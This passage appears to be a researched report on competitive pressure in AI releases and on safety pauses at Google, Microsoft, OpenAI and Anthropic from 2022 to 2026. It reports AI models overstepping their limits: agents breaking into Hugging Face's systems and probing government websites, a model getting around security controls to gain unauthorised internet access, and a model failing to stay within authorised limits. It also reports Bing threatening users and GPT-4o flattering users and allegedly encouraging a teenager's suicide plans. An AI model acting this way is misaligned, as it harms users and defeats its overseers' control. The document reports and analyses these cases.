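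ChatGPT put pressure on rivals to release their own products sooner. Google's management declared a "code red", which Grant and Metz compared to pulling the fire alarm, and proposed a "green lane" to shorten the review of possible harms. *Google's Rush to Win in AI Led to Ethical Lapses, Employees Say* (2023), a Bloomberg investigation published in Insurance Journal and based on internal documents and accounts from 18 current and former workers, reports that leaders then decided the public might forgive a faulty product if Google called it an experiment. It also reports that Jen Gennai, who led AI governance, told her reviewers in December that a product might not need to score 99 per cent on "fairness", the company's term for reducing bias. A score of 80 or 85 might be enough for a launch, although child safety still required 100.

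In February a Google employee wrote on an internal message board that Bard, the company's forthcoming chatbot, was "worse than useless: please do not launch". Nearly 7,000 colleagues viewed the note. One tester reported that Bard's advice on landing a plane would regularly lead to a crash. In March members of Gennai's team submitted an evaluation in which they said Bard was not ready because it could cause harm. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that Gennai overruled the evaluation. She replied that she had added to the reviewers' list of risks and sent the analysis to a group of senior leaders, who approved a limited launch with extra safeguards and warnings. Google opened Bard to the public on 21 March.

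Some Google staff thought the checks were sufficient and that Bard was safer than its competitors. Its mistakes were also far less dangerous than those of a faulty flight-control system, and users could see the warnings. The change in standards is more troubling than the launch. Gennai proposed a lower score for fairness because Google might not have time to reach the higher one. Nobody claimed to have found that bias did less harm than the company had thought.

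### A $100 billion mistake

Google announced Bard on 6 February 2023, six weeks before the public could use it. An advertisement showed the chatbot wrongly crediting the James Webb Space Telescope with the first picture of a planet outside the solar system, which a European telescope in Chile had taken years earlier. On 8 February shares in Google's parent company, Alphabet, fell by as much as 9 per cent, and the company lost about $100 billion in market value (Olson, 2023, *Google's AI new chatbot made a $100B mistake in a demo ad*).

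The factual error probably explains only part of the $100 billion loss. TechCentral also blames a disappointing company event and investors' fear that Google was losing ground to Microsoft. Microsoft's shares rose 3 per cent after it announced its own plans for ChatGPT, according to The Conversation. Investors were therefore pressing Google both to avoid embarrassing mistakes, which called for more checking, and to catch up, which left less time to check.

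### Bing and the faults of long conversations

On 7 February, Microsoft, which had invested billions of dollars in OpenAI, announced a chatbot for its search engine, Bing. "The race starts today, and we're going to move and move fast," chief executive Satya Nadella said at the launch (*Are we racing toward AI catastrophe?*, 2023).

Months before the launch, Microsoft's ethicists and other employees warned in documents that such a chatbot could spread disinformation and weaken critical thinking. A New York Times report excerpted in *In A.I. Race, Microsoft and Google Choose Speed Over Caution!* quotes a March email from Microsoft executive Sam Schillace. He called it an "absolutely fatal error" to worry at that moment about problems that Microsoft could fix later, because the first company to introduce a product would win in the long run and "sometimes the difference is measured in weeks".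 Microsoft and Google responded that they had limited the first releases and built filters against hate speech and obviously harmful content.

Microsoft admitted people to Bing's chatbot from a waiting list and, according to Fortune (2023), planned to extend access to millions of users within weeks. Some users soon found that Bing behaved strangely in long conversations. It insulted and threatened people, called itself Sydney, and told a New York Times columnist that it loved him and that he should leave his wife. On 17 February Microsoft limited users to five questions per conversation and 50 a day. The company said that conversations of 15 or more questions could confuse the model, and that it could improve such a product only by letting people use it.

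The quick fix supports Microsoft's argument for learning from real use, but the company could have learned about the problem before the launch. A user in India had described similar behaviour on a Microsoft support forum in November 2022, during an earlier trial. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told The New York Times in 2024 that Microsoft had tested an unreleased version of GPT-4 in India without waiting for approval from the safety board it shared with OpenAI. Microsoft first denied this, then confirmed it.

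### The request for a six-month pause

OpenAI released GPT-4, a considerably more capable model, on 14 March 2023. Later that month the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risks, published an open letter, *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), calling on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The institute said that the pause should be public and verifiable and include every key developer, and that governments should impose a moratorium if the companies did not agree quickly. During the pause, laboratories and independent experts would write shared safety rules, with outside audits, to ensure that AI systems were safe "beyond a reasonable doubt".

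The letter placed the burden of proof on the developers. Other AI research could have continued during a pause, and existing users would have lost nothing because the letter did not call for any product to be withdrawn.

More than 30,000 people eventually signed the letter. They included AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, and OpenAI co-founder Elon Musk. Pranksters added some false names before the official launch. The chief executives of OpenAI, Google and Anthropic did not sign. Musk registered a new AI company, xAI, in the same month as the letter.

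The Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) cited the Asilomar conference on recombinant DNA as proof that a pause could work. But leading researchers in that field had themselves signed the 1974 request for a pause, and most American laboratories doing the work depended on government grants. The 2023 signatories were mostly asking other people to stop, and no one funding large training runs was threatening to withhold the money.

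Critics attacked the letter from several directions.

- **It was too vague.** Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that it lacked "most technical nuance about where we need the pause". The organisers answered that a limit could apply to the total computation used in training, a reasonable proxy for a model's power.
- **Others would catch up.** Bill Gates doubted that asking one group to pause would solve anything. The organisers replied that all the leading developers would stop together and that six months was too short for anyone else to overtake them.
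- **It addressed the wrong dangers.** Gebru and other researchers thought that talk of superhuman machines drew attention away from present harms such as bias. The organisers said that they cared about both.
- **It asked for too little.** Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, wanted an indefinite halt, because he thought that making such systems safe could take decades.

The organisers conceded that new regulators and laws would take longer than six months, so the pause might have ended before they were in place. The biologists had set two conditions for resuming work, and research could meet either one. In 2023, nobody knew how to show that an AI model was safe beyond a reasonable doubt, so the companies would have had to choose between an open-ended halt and resuming work on a fixed date.

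A more general objection is that people discover harms by using a technology. The economic model in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (Gans, 2024) shows that the case for early release depends heavily on whether the release can be reversed. To use invented figures, suppose a product brings benefits worth 10 a year but has a 40 per cent chance of doing 30 a year in damage. The first year has an expected loss of 2 (10 − 0.4 × 30 = −2). If that year reveals any damage and the maker can then withdraw the product, the second year has an expected gain of 6 (0.6 × 10), and the two-year total is an expected gain of 4. If the maker can't withdraw it, the second year also has an expected loss of 2, and the total is an expected loss of 4.

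Gans treats the letter as a call to pause adoption, but the signatories wanted to pause only the training of larger models. During the pause, people would have kept using GPT-4 and discovering its faults. His argument is a better defence of releasing ChatGPT than of training its successors without a pause.

No leading laboratory announced a pause. Altman said in April that OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and would not "for some time", so the company may have complied for a while without agreeing to do so. In May Google announced that it was training Gemini, its answer to GPT-4. On the day the letter made headlines, the British government promised to avoid "heavy-handed legislation", according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2023), and Bove (2023) reported that Microsoft and Amazon had cut their AI ethics teams. Max Tegmark, who organised the letter, told The Guardian (2023) six months later that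 he had not expected companies to stop, and that executives were locked in a "race to the bottom". The organisers had already written in March that the companies would probably like a pause but felt unable to take one alone.

### The board that said no

OpenAI's board had the formal power to overrule its executives. The board ran a nonprofit that controlled the company selling ChatGPT. Its directors had a duty to the nonprofit's mission of benefiting humanity and no obligation to maximise investors' returns. On 17 November 2023, four of the six directors dismissed Sam Altman, the chief executive. They said he had not been "consistently candid" with them, but gave no examples.

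One of the four, Helen Toner, had co-written a paper that autumn contrasting Anthropic's decision to hold back Claude with the "frantic corner-cutting" that ChatGPT seemed to have set off among its rivals. Altman had complained to her about the paper. Toner later said that the board learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter, and that Altman had repeatedly given directors inaccurate information about the company's safety processes.

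Investors began pressing for Altman's return the weekend after OpenAI's board dismissed him. Microsoft, which had committed about $13 billion to OpenAI, offered jobs to Altman and any employee who wanted to follow him. More than 700 of roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to join Microsoft unless the board resigned. Ilya Sutskever, a director who had voted to dismiss Altman, signed it too. Many employees stood to make money from a planned share sale that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion, but they may also have objected in good faith to the board removing their leader without explaining why. Late on 21 November, OpenAI announced that Altman would return. Three of the four directors who had dismissed him left the board.

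A law firm that reviewed the affair for the new board concluded in March 2024 that the dismissal resulted from a breakdown of trust, not from concerns about product safety or the pace of development. The episode therefore did not directly test whether a board could stop a dangerous release, but it did show what would happen if one tried without the support of staff and investors. The directors had the legal right to dismiss Altman. But if they had insisted on it and nearly all the staff had moved to Microsoft, the same people would have continued the same work at a company with no such board, and the directors would have lost their power over later decisions.

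At Anthropic, a separate trust whose members own no shares in the company can elect and dismiss some of its directors. TIME reported that the trust would control three of the five board seats by November 2024. This protects directors from shareholders, but the company still needs employees and capital.

### From months of testing to days

OpenAI spent about six months testing and adjusting GPT-4 before its release. It launched the next major model, GPT-4o, on 13 May 2024, the day before Google's annual developer conference. In July, The Washington Post reported that staff had squeezed the tests for catastrophic risks into one week, and that the company had sent invitations to a launch party before it knew the results. "We basically failed at the process," one person told the newspaper. OpenAI acknowledged that the launch was stressful for its staff but denied cutting corners.

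In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was giving its staff and outside testers only days to evaluate some new models, down from months. One person who had tested GPT-4 said some of its dangerous capabilities had emerged only after two months of testing. Others complained that the company sometimes tested an earlier version of a model than the one it released. OpenAI said it had made testing more efficient, partly by automating it, and that the versions it tested were essentially the same as those it released. Its head of safety systems said the company balanced speed and thoroughness well.

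Both reports relied heavily on anonymous sources, and neither showed that a shorter test had missed a particular danger. Automated tests may well do in a day what once took a person weeks, but they speed up only the search for dangers someone has already thought of. The tester of GPT-4 was describing dangers that people discovered by working with the model for a long time. The pressure on schedules did not ease that year. In December 2025 Altman declared a "code red" of his own because Google's Gemini was catching up (Goldman, 2025, *Sam Altman declares 'Code Red' as Google's Gemini surges*).

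### The update that agreed with everyone

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI finished releasing an update that made GPT-4o flatter its users and agree with almost anything they wrote. People posted examples of it praising absurd business plans or encouraging someone to stop taking medication. OpenAI began restoring the earlier version on 28 April.

OpenAI published an unusually frank explanation in May. The company's automated tests and a trial with a small group of users had gone well. Some expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for excessive agreement and launched the update because the trial users liked it. The company called this the wrong decision. One likely cause of the excessive agreement was a new use of users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. In 2023, Riedl had described such ratings as a real advantage that OpenAI gained from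 releasing its models early. They can improve a model, but people also tend to give a thumbs-up to answers that flatter them.

### Users who wanted the old model back

OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 on 7 August 2025 and removed the older model from ChatGPT the same day. Many users protested, and some wrote that they had lost a friend. Altman promised the next day that paying subscribers could have GPT-4o back, and they had it within a week. OpenAI (2026) explained that some subscribers wanted more time to move their creative work to a new model and preferred GPT-4o's "conversational style and warmth".

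The company had seen signs of attachment a year earlier. Its August 2024 safety report on GPT-4o noted that testers had used language that suggested an emotional bond, such as "This is our last day together". The report called for more study of the long-term effects.

Critics of GPT-4o saw harm in the same qualities. Later in August 2025, the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian who had died by suicide, sued OpenAI. They alleged that GPT-4o had encouraged their son to depend on it and had helped him plan his death, and that the company had rushed its safety tests. OpenAI denied responsibility. Even if the family's account is correct, one case cannot show how often the model caused such harm or how many lonely people it helped.

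On 29 January 2026 OpenAI announced that it would permanently remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February. It said that newer models now offered the warmth people had asked for and that only 0.1 per cent of users still chose GPT-4o each day. If OpenAI counted all users, that figure understates the model's popularity, because most people use ChatGPT free and only subscribers could choose GPT-4o. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users in late 2025, so 0.1 per cent could still mean several hundred thousand people. TechRadar reported fresh anger, but this time the company removed the model on the planned date.

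| What the company withdrew | Time since release | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's Tay, 2016 | Less than a day | It stayed offline |
| Meta's Galactica, November 2022 | Three days | It stayed offline |
| The flattering GPT-4o update, April 2025 | About three days | Users went back to the earlier version |
| GPT-4o, August 2025 | 15 months | OpenAI restored it for subscribers within a week |
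| GPT-4o, February 2026 | 21 months | It stayed withdrawn from ChatGPT |

### How attachment makes withdrawal harder

Attachment to a model is a form of lock-in that doesn't depend on factories or long contracts. Users get used to a model's manner and build habits around it, and a replacement that scores better on every test may still feel unfamiliar. *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) cites a psychologist who attributes the difficulty of letting go to "feel-good hormones." Users could build their own versions because OpenAI kept selling software developers access to GPT-4o, so even the final withdrawal was incomplete.

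Attachment also distorts the evidence a company receives. Users who lose a model they love complain at once and can cancel their subscriptions. Users who have gradually become more isolated because of the model may not notice the harm, and may be among those who most want to keep it. The AIDS patients who protested outside the FDA also demanded a product before the evidence was complete, but later trials could establish whether a drug had kept people alive. A company can't determine whether a chatbot is good for users by surveying how much they like it. Their preference is still evidence of a benefit, particularly for those who used GPT-4o for writing and had no reason to think it was harming them.

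In the earlier example based on Gans's model, releasing the product was worthwhile because the maker could withdraw it if it proved harmful. If protests would force the maker to restore a harmful product half the time, the expected gain falls from 4 to zero. A company that wants to learn from early release therefore has a reason to prevent users from becoming strongly attached to a model, or at least to tell them from the start when it will be retired. It also has a commercial reason to encourage attachment, since attached customers keep paying. Noam Shazeer, the founder of the chatbot company Character.AI, said in 2023 that engagement rose by more than 30 per cent the first time he applied user feedback to his product.

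## Slowdowns at AI companies in 2026: what was paused, and what pressed against it

No leading AI laboratory announced a pause in response to the 2023 open letter. In 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta each held something back, citing safety.

A new version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped the company's pledge to stop development if its safeguards were inadequate. The policy describes the safeguards Anthropic's models need as they become more capable. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. One argument for the change is that a company that stops alone may hand the lead to a less careful one. But the exception for lacking a significant lead could apply most of the time, because the leading American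 companies are rarely more than a few months apart, according to a later account by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei.

### The summer pauses

In July, employees of AI companies published a letter asking the field to prepare for a slowdown in case it needed one. *The Pacing of the Frontier*, by the blogger thezvi, describes the debate that followed over when slowing down would be prudent and whether it made sense to prepare. That month, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Anthropic and other developers reported similar but less severe incidents. Many people who had treated a slowdown as a distant possibility became more alarmed.

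On 18 August, OpenAI announced a two-week pause in *reinforcement learning* for models it was preparing to release. In this stage of training, a model attempts tasks and software rewards it for succeeding. OpenAI also delayed its largest planned run until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). Six days after starting that run, it began releasing a new flagship model, GPT-6 Astra.

Anthropic made a similar but vaguer announcement on 31 August in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). It had halted external tests of its models' hacking skills, and for several weeks it had stopped using the riskier exercises in its reinforcement learning.

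### Amodei's first essay

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September 2026, Amodei made a general case for going slower, for two reasons. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since the summer, mainly because AI models were helping to build their successors. The second was that within 6 to 12 months, a group of agents as badly behaved as those in the July incident, but more capable, might do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

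The 2023 letter had made little sense to him because he could not see how anyone would have used the extra time. That year's models could not act coherently in the world or deceive people to any great extent, so studying them to learn how to control a dangerous AI would have been like studying bacteria to understand human psychology. By 2026 the models had the faults that researchers needed to study. He believed that an extra year or two before AI reached critical levels of ability could greatly reduce the risk of a disaster if researchers used the time well.

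Amodei wanted companies to take enough time over safeguards, and outsiders to confirm that they had. He was not asking anyone to stop training models. Anthropic therefore committed to *embedded evaluators*, independent assessors with ongoing access to the company close to an employee's. He compared them to the supervisors that some regulators place inside banks.

Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk, whose companies compete with Anthropic, responded favourably. Anthropic kept to a busy schedule and launched Claude Opus 5.5 ten days after the essay.

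### OpenAI's September pause

In September, OpenAI stopped far more than it had in August. On 20 September, one of its models got around security controls during training and gained internet access it was not supposed to have. OpenAI stopped that run, and by 25 September it had decided to "pause all other training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use" for its most capable models, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). *Inference* means running a model that has already finished training, so the pause covered some internal use as well as training.

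*Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) also attributes the delay to the unauthorised internet access. The Associated Press had instead linked it to incidents over the summer in which OpenAI's agents probed American government websites. OpenAI set no date and said it would resume only when it was confident in its additional safeguards.

On 28 September the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had also shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. According to Reuters' account of that report, the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests. Earlier that month, Mark Zuckerberg had said that Meta delayed one of its Muse models over safety and security concerns, although he implied that the industry didn't need to slow down.

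Companies can also give a model to a limited group instead of delaying it for everyone, as Anthropic did in 2026 with Mythos.

### What Anthropic announced on 30 November

Amodei published a second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), on 30 November. Most of it concerned the laws he wanted Congress to pass, but he also described four delays at his own company.

The best-known slowdown was Anthropic's decision to delay pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November 2026 to January 2027. The company wanted time to protect the model's weights from theft and to improve its *alignment*, the degree to which a model behaves as its developers intend. Amodei said that no particular incident had prompted the decision and that Anthropic wanted "to hold ourselves to a higher standard of safety", according to an Associated Press report carried by WPXI.

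Anthropic had separately paused the general release of new frontier models because its *misuse classifiers*, programs that check what people ask a model to do and try to catch dangerous requests, were not good enough. The pause would last until the classifiers improved. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) quotes this reason and treats the pause as part of the six-week delay, but the quoted passage gives no date.

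The third delay was a limit Anthropic had placed on its own staff's use of one frontier model while it continued testing and strengthened its monitoring. The fourth was the 14-day wait before a newly trained frontier model could help develop its successors. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) describes the wait as a trial and adds that staff could use the model for safety and security research during the two weeks, once the company had judged it safe for internal use.

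The table lists the delays at OpenAI and Anthropic, with the people who were in a position to check each one.

| Announced or reported | Company | What stopped | Stated reason | Length | Who could check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18 August | OpenAI | Training: some reinforcement learning, including its largest planned run | Response to the July incident | Two weeks; the large run waited until 28 August | OpenAI's staff |
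| 31 August | Anthropic | Training: riskier reinforcement learning exercises; also external hacking tests | Alignment and security | Several weeks for the training exercises | Anthropic's staff |
| By 25 September | OpenAI | Training, evaluation and some use of its most capable models | A model gained unauthorised internet access | Until OpenAI was confident in new safeguards | OpenAI's staff |
| 28 September | OpenAI | Release of GPT-6.1 Astra | The model did not reliably stay within authorised limits | Shelved, with the October date dropped | Anyone could see that it was not on sale |
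| 30 November | Anthropic | Release of new frontier models | Weak misuse classifiers | Until the classifiers improved | Anyone could see which models were on sale |
| 30 November | Anthropic | Full internal use of one model | More testing and monitoring | While that work continued | Staff and embedded evaluators |
| 30 November | Anthropic | Pretraining of the next model | Security of the weights, and alignment | At least six weeks | Staff and embedded evaluators |
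| 30 November | Anthropic | Use of new frontier models to improve their successors | Time for people to study them | 14 days, as a trial | Staff and embedded evaluators |

### What an evaluator could confirm

By 30 November Anthropic had given access to three organizations, METR (a nonprofit that tests AI models), SecureBio (a biosecurity group) and Accenture (a consulting firm). Pretraining a frontier model occupies so many chips that an evaluator with good access should be able to tell whether a company has begun, though people outside the company cannot.

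It is harder to confirm that caution delayed a training run, because runs can also slip when chips arrive late or the data isn't ready. An evaluator could rule out these causes only by seeing the original plan and checking that everything else was in place in November. The reasons for shelving a release are also hard to confirm. Outsiders knew that OpenAI had not released GPT-6.1 Astra, but they had to take the company's word for how the model had behaved in tests.

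The blogger thezvi writes in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI had given the evaluators the full employee-like access they were promised, though he praises both companies for letting them in. He thinks the main obstacle was protecting intellectual property, which made access expensive and annoying even for a company with nothing to hide. His account is plausible because the details of how a company trains its models are among its most valuable secrets, and an evaluator judging whether the training is safe has to see many of them.

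### Why a short delay is expensive

Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in an industry where American companies are rarely more than a few months ahead of each other or more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. A six-week delay would use up nearly half of a three-month lead.

Pausing is expensive for these companies because they pay for research, staff and computing power before a model earns anything, and long contracts fix much of this spending. They then have a short time to earn the money back, because customers can switch to a better model as soon as a rival releases one.

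Suppose a company spends $6 billion to develop a model that earns $500 million a week, after running costs, until a rival overtakes it 24 weeks later. The table shows what happens if the company waits six weeks before releasing the model, assuming that the development cost stays the same and the model earns nothing once the rival overtakes it.

| | Weeks in the lead | Earnings | Development cost | Profit |
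|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody waits | 24 | $12 billion | $6 billion | $6 billion |
| The company waits alone | 18 | $9 billion | $6 billion | $3 billion |
| The company and its rival both wait | 24 | $12 billion | $6 billion | $6 billion |

Waiting alone reduces the company's earnings by a quarter but its profit by half, because it has already spent the $6 billion. A power station that will run for 40 years would lose only about 0.3 per cent of its working life to the same delay. If both companies wait, each still pays for six more weeks of staff and computing power, but neither falls behind the other. An AI company could therefore sincerely want the whole industry to slow down and still be reluctant to go first.

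The example probably overstates what Anthropic's pretraining delay cost. The company could use some of its computing power to serve customers of its existing models, and it continued smaller research projects, which might make the January run better or cheaper. Mint's *Anthropic to join Nasdaq 100* (2026) reports revenue of $33.24 billion for the first nine months of 2026, which is about $5 billion every six weeks. A training delay would put some later revenue at risk, but probably much less than six weeks' worth.

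The pause on public releases cost more per week. By the time a model is ready for sale, the company has already paid most of its costs, and each week of delay uses up part of the short period in which the model can be sold. Anthropic acknowledged "costly delays to both commercial release and internal deployment".

### Rivals, shareholders and the White House

Google did not wait, releasing four frontier models in its Gemini 4 series between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). Google claimed that the last of them, Gemini 4 Neon, ranked first on an independent index of how well AI agents write software. Freedom Bunker is openly hostile to Amodei's proposals, but the releases were public. Google had also said in September that it was seeing early signs of AI models improving themselves, the development that most worried Amodei.

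Anthropic was meanwhile preparing to sell shares to the public for the first time, which requires a prospectus describing the company's business and risks. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* puts the full document at 335 pages. Anthropic warned investors that its technology could pose catastrophic or existential risks to humanity, and that new models might develop so quickly that it would not have time to evaluate and safeguard them. Companies commonly list many risks when they sell shares, as the finance professor Jay Ritter pointed out, so the number of pages proves little. The warning about speed is more revealing, because Anthropic was raising money that would help it work faster.

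The company also warned that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover the harm from an AI catastrophe. Much of the cost would then fall on victims or taxpayers, as it would have after a large nuclear accident in the 1960s.

Shareholders had little formal power to object to a delay, because the shares Anthropic sold to the public do not give their owners voting control. But they can still sell, and a low share price makes it more expensive to raise money and to keep staff who are paid partly in shares. EconoTimes' *ANT Climbs as MSCI’s Dec. 1 Anthropic Addition Approaches* (2026) reports that as many as 303 million securities that their owners had been barred from selling could become eligible for sale on 15 December. These were worth about $32 billion at the closing price on the day of Amodei's second essay, so many people close to the company had a large personal interest in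 its share price that month.

The federal government was not asking for a slowdown either. On 29 September President Trump promised never to "stifle" AI, according to the Associated Press. The same day, he and the heads of six technology companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, signed an agreement that the companies would police themselves. The agreement is voluntary and has no legal force, so a company that slows down cannot rely on it to hold back the others.

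Some public pressure favoured slowing down. Johnson reports that a voter backlash against AI, data centres and Silicon Valley's political influence helped shape November's midterm elections. Hakeem Jeffries, the Democratic leader in the House of Representatives, had promised in September that AI regulation would be a top priority if his party won a majority, which it did. An AI company that expects stricter laws may gain by adopting some of the requirements early, particularly if it hopes to influence how the laws are written.

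### What investors were willing to accept

Anthropic raised about $81.3 billion in the largest initial public offering on record, selling shares at $83 each. The shares began trading on 19 November at $111.50, and the company was briefly worth more than $2 trillion. The share price then fell below $83 before recovering, and Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* put the company's value at around $1.3 trillion.

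The offering suggests that Anthropic could afford to wait. Even if a six-week delay had cost it all its revenue for those weeks, the loss would have been about 6 per cent of what it had just raised. The offering would cover less than a sixth of the $517 billion that its recent agreements for computing power might cost, but those payments are spread over years, and a six-week delay to one model would not make them impossible.

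Amodei announced the pretraining delay 11 days after trading began, so the offering is not evidence of what investors thought of it. Investors did buy the shares even though they knew he had called in September for slower progress and could have read the warnings in the prospectus.

Anthropic's shares rose by 15.9 per cent to close at $106.45 when Amodei announced the delay on 30 November, but investors' approval of the company's caution may explain only part of the rise. The shares had already risen by about 11 per cent in the previous session. MSCI, which compiles share indexes that many funds copy, was about to add Anthropic to one of its main indexes, and those funds have to buy the shares in an index whatever they think of a company's plans. CFi.CN's *AI安全框架与MSCI纳入提振Anthropic股价* (2026) attributes the rise partly to these purchases, along with favourable new ratings from several brokers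 and bargain hunting after the earlier fall. It also suggests that the essay reassured some investors about how carefully Anthropic was developing its models.

In the essay, Amodei also wrote that Anthropic was replacing outside software with its own programs as a security measure, and that Claude had made this much faster. Shares in the software companies Salesforce, Adobe and Workday fell during the day as investors considered that other customers might do the same. Some buyers of Anthropic's shares may have been responding to this news more than to the delay.

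The size of the rise is another reason for doubt. If the company was worth $2 trillion when its shares were at about $115, the gain on 30 November added roughly $250 billion to its value. A six-week delay in training one model could hardly be worth that much to shareholders, even if it prevented a serious accident. At most, the figures show that the announcement did not frighten investors enough to outweigh everything else that happened that day.

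MarketWatch's *Anthropic's stock keeps rising* (2026) reports that the company's shares rose again on 1 December, when an analyst at the investment bank Baird recommended them and called the general mood about AI "too bearish". Two days later, the Nasdaq exchange said it would add Anthropic to its index of 100 large companies on 21 December. By then the shares had risen above the price at which they first traded, but Reuters' *Anthropic secures Nasdaq 100 spot after volatile post-IPO ride* (2026) notes that investors were still working out how to value the company.

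### A company moving twice as fast

A few weeks before the second essay, the nonprofit METR published an estimate of how quickly Anthropic was improving its models. Anthropic had invited METR's researchers to review internal data and interview staff. The researchers concluded that the models' ability to do "well specified tasks" was improving about twice as fast as a year earlier, and they believed that help from AI explained much of the speedup.

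The finding supports the first of Amodei's reasons for slowing down, and it comes from outside the company. The estimate covers only tasks with a clear goal, so it does not show that all of Anthropic's research has doubled in speed. Deciding which experiment to run, or noticing that a result is suspicious, may not have become easier at the same rate.

A six-week delay also looks small beside a doubling in speed. If Anthropic made no progress for six weeks of a year and worked at twice the old rate for the other 46, it would still achieve as much as in 92 weeks at the old rate. In practice most of its research continued during the delay, so the slowdown would be smaller still. At the faster pace, the company gives up twice as much progress for each week it waits. But people also have less time to study each model before the next one is ready, which is the problem the 14-day wait was supposed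 to ease.

Amodei had written in September that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger. The six-week delay is about a ninth of one year, and it gives the world no extra time if another company reaches the same level of ability first. It is more useful to Anthropic, which can use the weeks to find faults in its next model before training it.

Anthropic appeared to be using the time. It had moved dozens of technical staff from making models more capable to safety and security, and was moving more than 100 others. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* adds that the company had found and fixed more than 18,000 internal security problems. A commenter on StanislavKrym's LessWrong post *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) argued that these transfers were a sacrifice, and that the announcement was therefore more than a delay. That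 seems right, because a company that starts training six weeks late can make up much of the lost time if its staff stay on the same projects, but not easily if it has moved many of its researchers to other work.

### The critics and the company's answer

In September, Dave Karpf, a longtime critic of technology executives' manifestos, objected to Anthropic's part in deciding how fast the industry should go. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agreed with Amodei that commercial incentives could cause a race to the bottom. But Anthropic was winning that race, had begun making a profit and was preparing to sell its shares. He thought the public should take Amodei's warnings seriously enough to stop entrusting him with so much power.

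Other critics suspected Amodei of trying to shut out competitors. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, argued that only laboratories with large legal teams could comply with the laws Amodei wanted, and that the established companies would end up writing the rules. He also objected that Amodei had written at length about how to make AI trustworthy but had not discussed how to make the officials regulating it trustworthy.

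The accusation is stronger against the proposed laws than against the pretraining delay. If every company slowed down equally, the leader would stay ahead, and a new company trying to catch up would have to meet requirements that the leaders didn't face when they were growing. Amodei would exempt smaller companies, but that would not help one trying to reach the frontier. The delay gave rivals six weeks to overtake Anthropic. It might still serve Anthropic's interests by making the proposed laws more likely to pass, but the company would be risking a lot for that benefit.

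Thezvi complained that Anthropic was doing too little. He considered even its best practices badly inadequate for the danger, and objected that the company was hurrying towards superhuman AI to set an example on the way. Amodei conceded part of this, writing that a company has more influence over the others when it leads, but that leading also speeds up the whole field.

His defence was that good practices spread. When people turned down other companies to join Anthropic, he asked them to tell those companies which of Anthropic's safety practices had persuaded them. He said that after a few did, the other companies became much more interested in those practices. This is his own account, and a candidate who wants to please a new employer may exaggerate how much a safety policy mattered. But OpenAI did match Anthropic's commitment to embedded evaluators, as Altman had promised to do within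 days of the first essay.

Amodei still opposed a complete halt. He thought it was neither feasible nor desirable, because AI would bring great benefits and authoritarian governments might build it first. He also believed that companies could build AI safely, and promised that Anthropic would stop if it came to think otherwise. Thezvi answered that Amodei had not explained why he believed this or how he would find out if he was wrong.

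Anthropic presented its measures as experiments rather than permanent commitments. Amodei said the company would postpone pretraining again if it was not satisfied with its progress by January. The embedded evaluators could report what they had seen but could not make the company wait.

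## What made pauses fail or hold

Somebody warned of a danger in all eight cases, which was a condition for including them. The cases differed in how firm the warning was, who wanted speed, and who had the power to stop.

| Case | Was the danger known beforehand? | Who pressed for speed | Who could say no | What ended or prevented the pause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaded petrol | Yes, experts warned the inventor in 1922 | The makers | States and cities, but no federal official | A seven-month study found no proof of harm |
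| Polio vaccine | Partly, since one maker's samples had paralysed monkeys | Parents and a charity | The federal vaccine laboratory | A successful trial brought a licence within hours; new tests later ended the suspension |
| Nuclear power | Suspected, and tests in 1970 and 1971 added to the doubts | Reactor makers, utilities and Congress | The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) | The AEC set interim criteria and kept issuing licences |
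| Recombinant DNA | Suspected, but nobody had shown it | Researchers, and later companies | The few scientists able to do the work, and their main funder | It held for seven months, until scientists agreed on containment |
| Drug approval | Suspected with thalidomide, partly known with AIDS drugs | A maker, then patients and Congress | The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) | Merrell never won approval for thalidomide; protests and deadlines shortened later reviews |
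| Boeing 737 MAX | Yes, inside Boeing from 2012 | Boeing, because of Airbus | The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) and Boeing's project managers | Officials relied on advice to pilots until a second crash |
| Chatbots, 2022 to 2025 | Partly, since staff and testers reported faults | Rivals and investors, later users | Company executives and, on paper, OpenAI's board | ChatGPT's release ended its rivals' caution |
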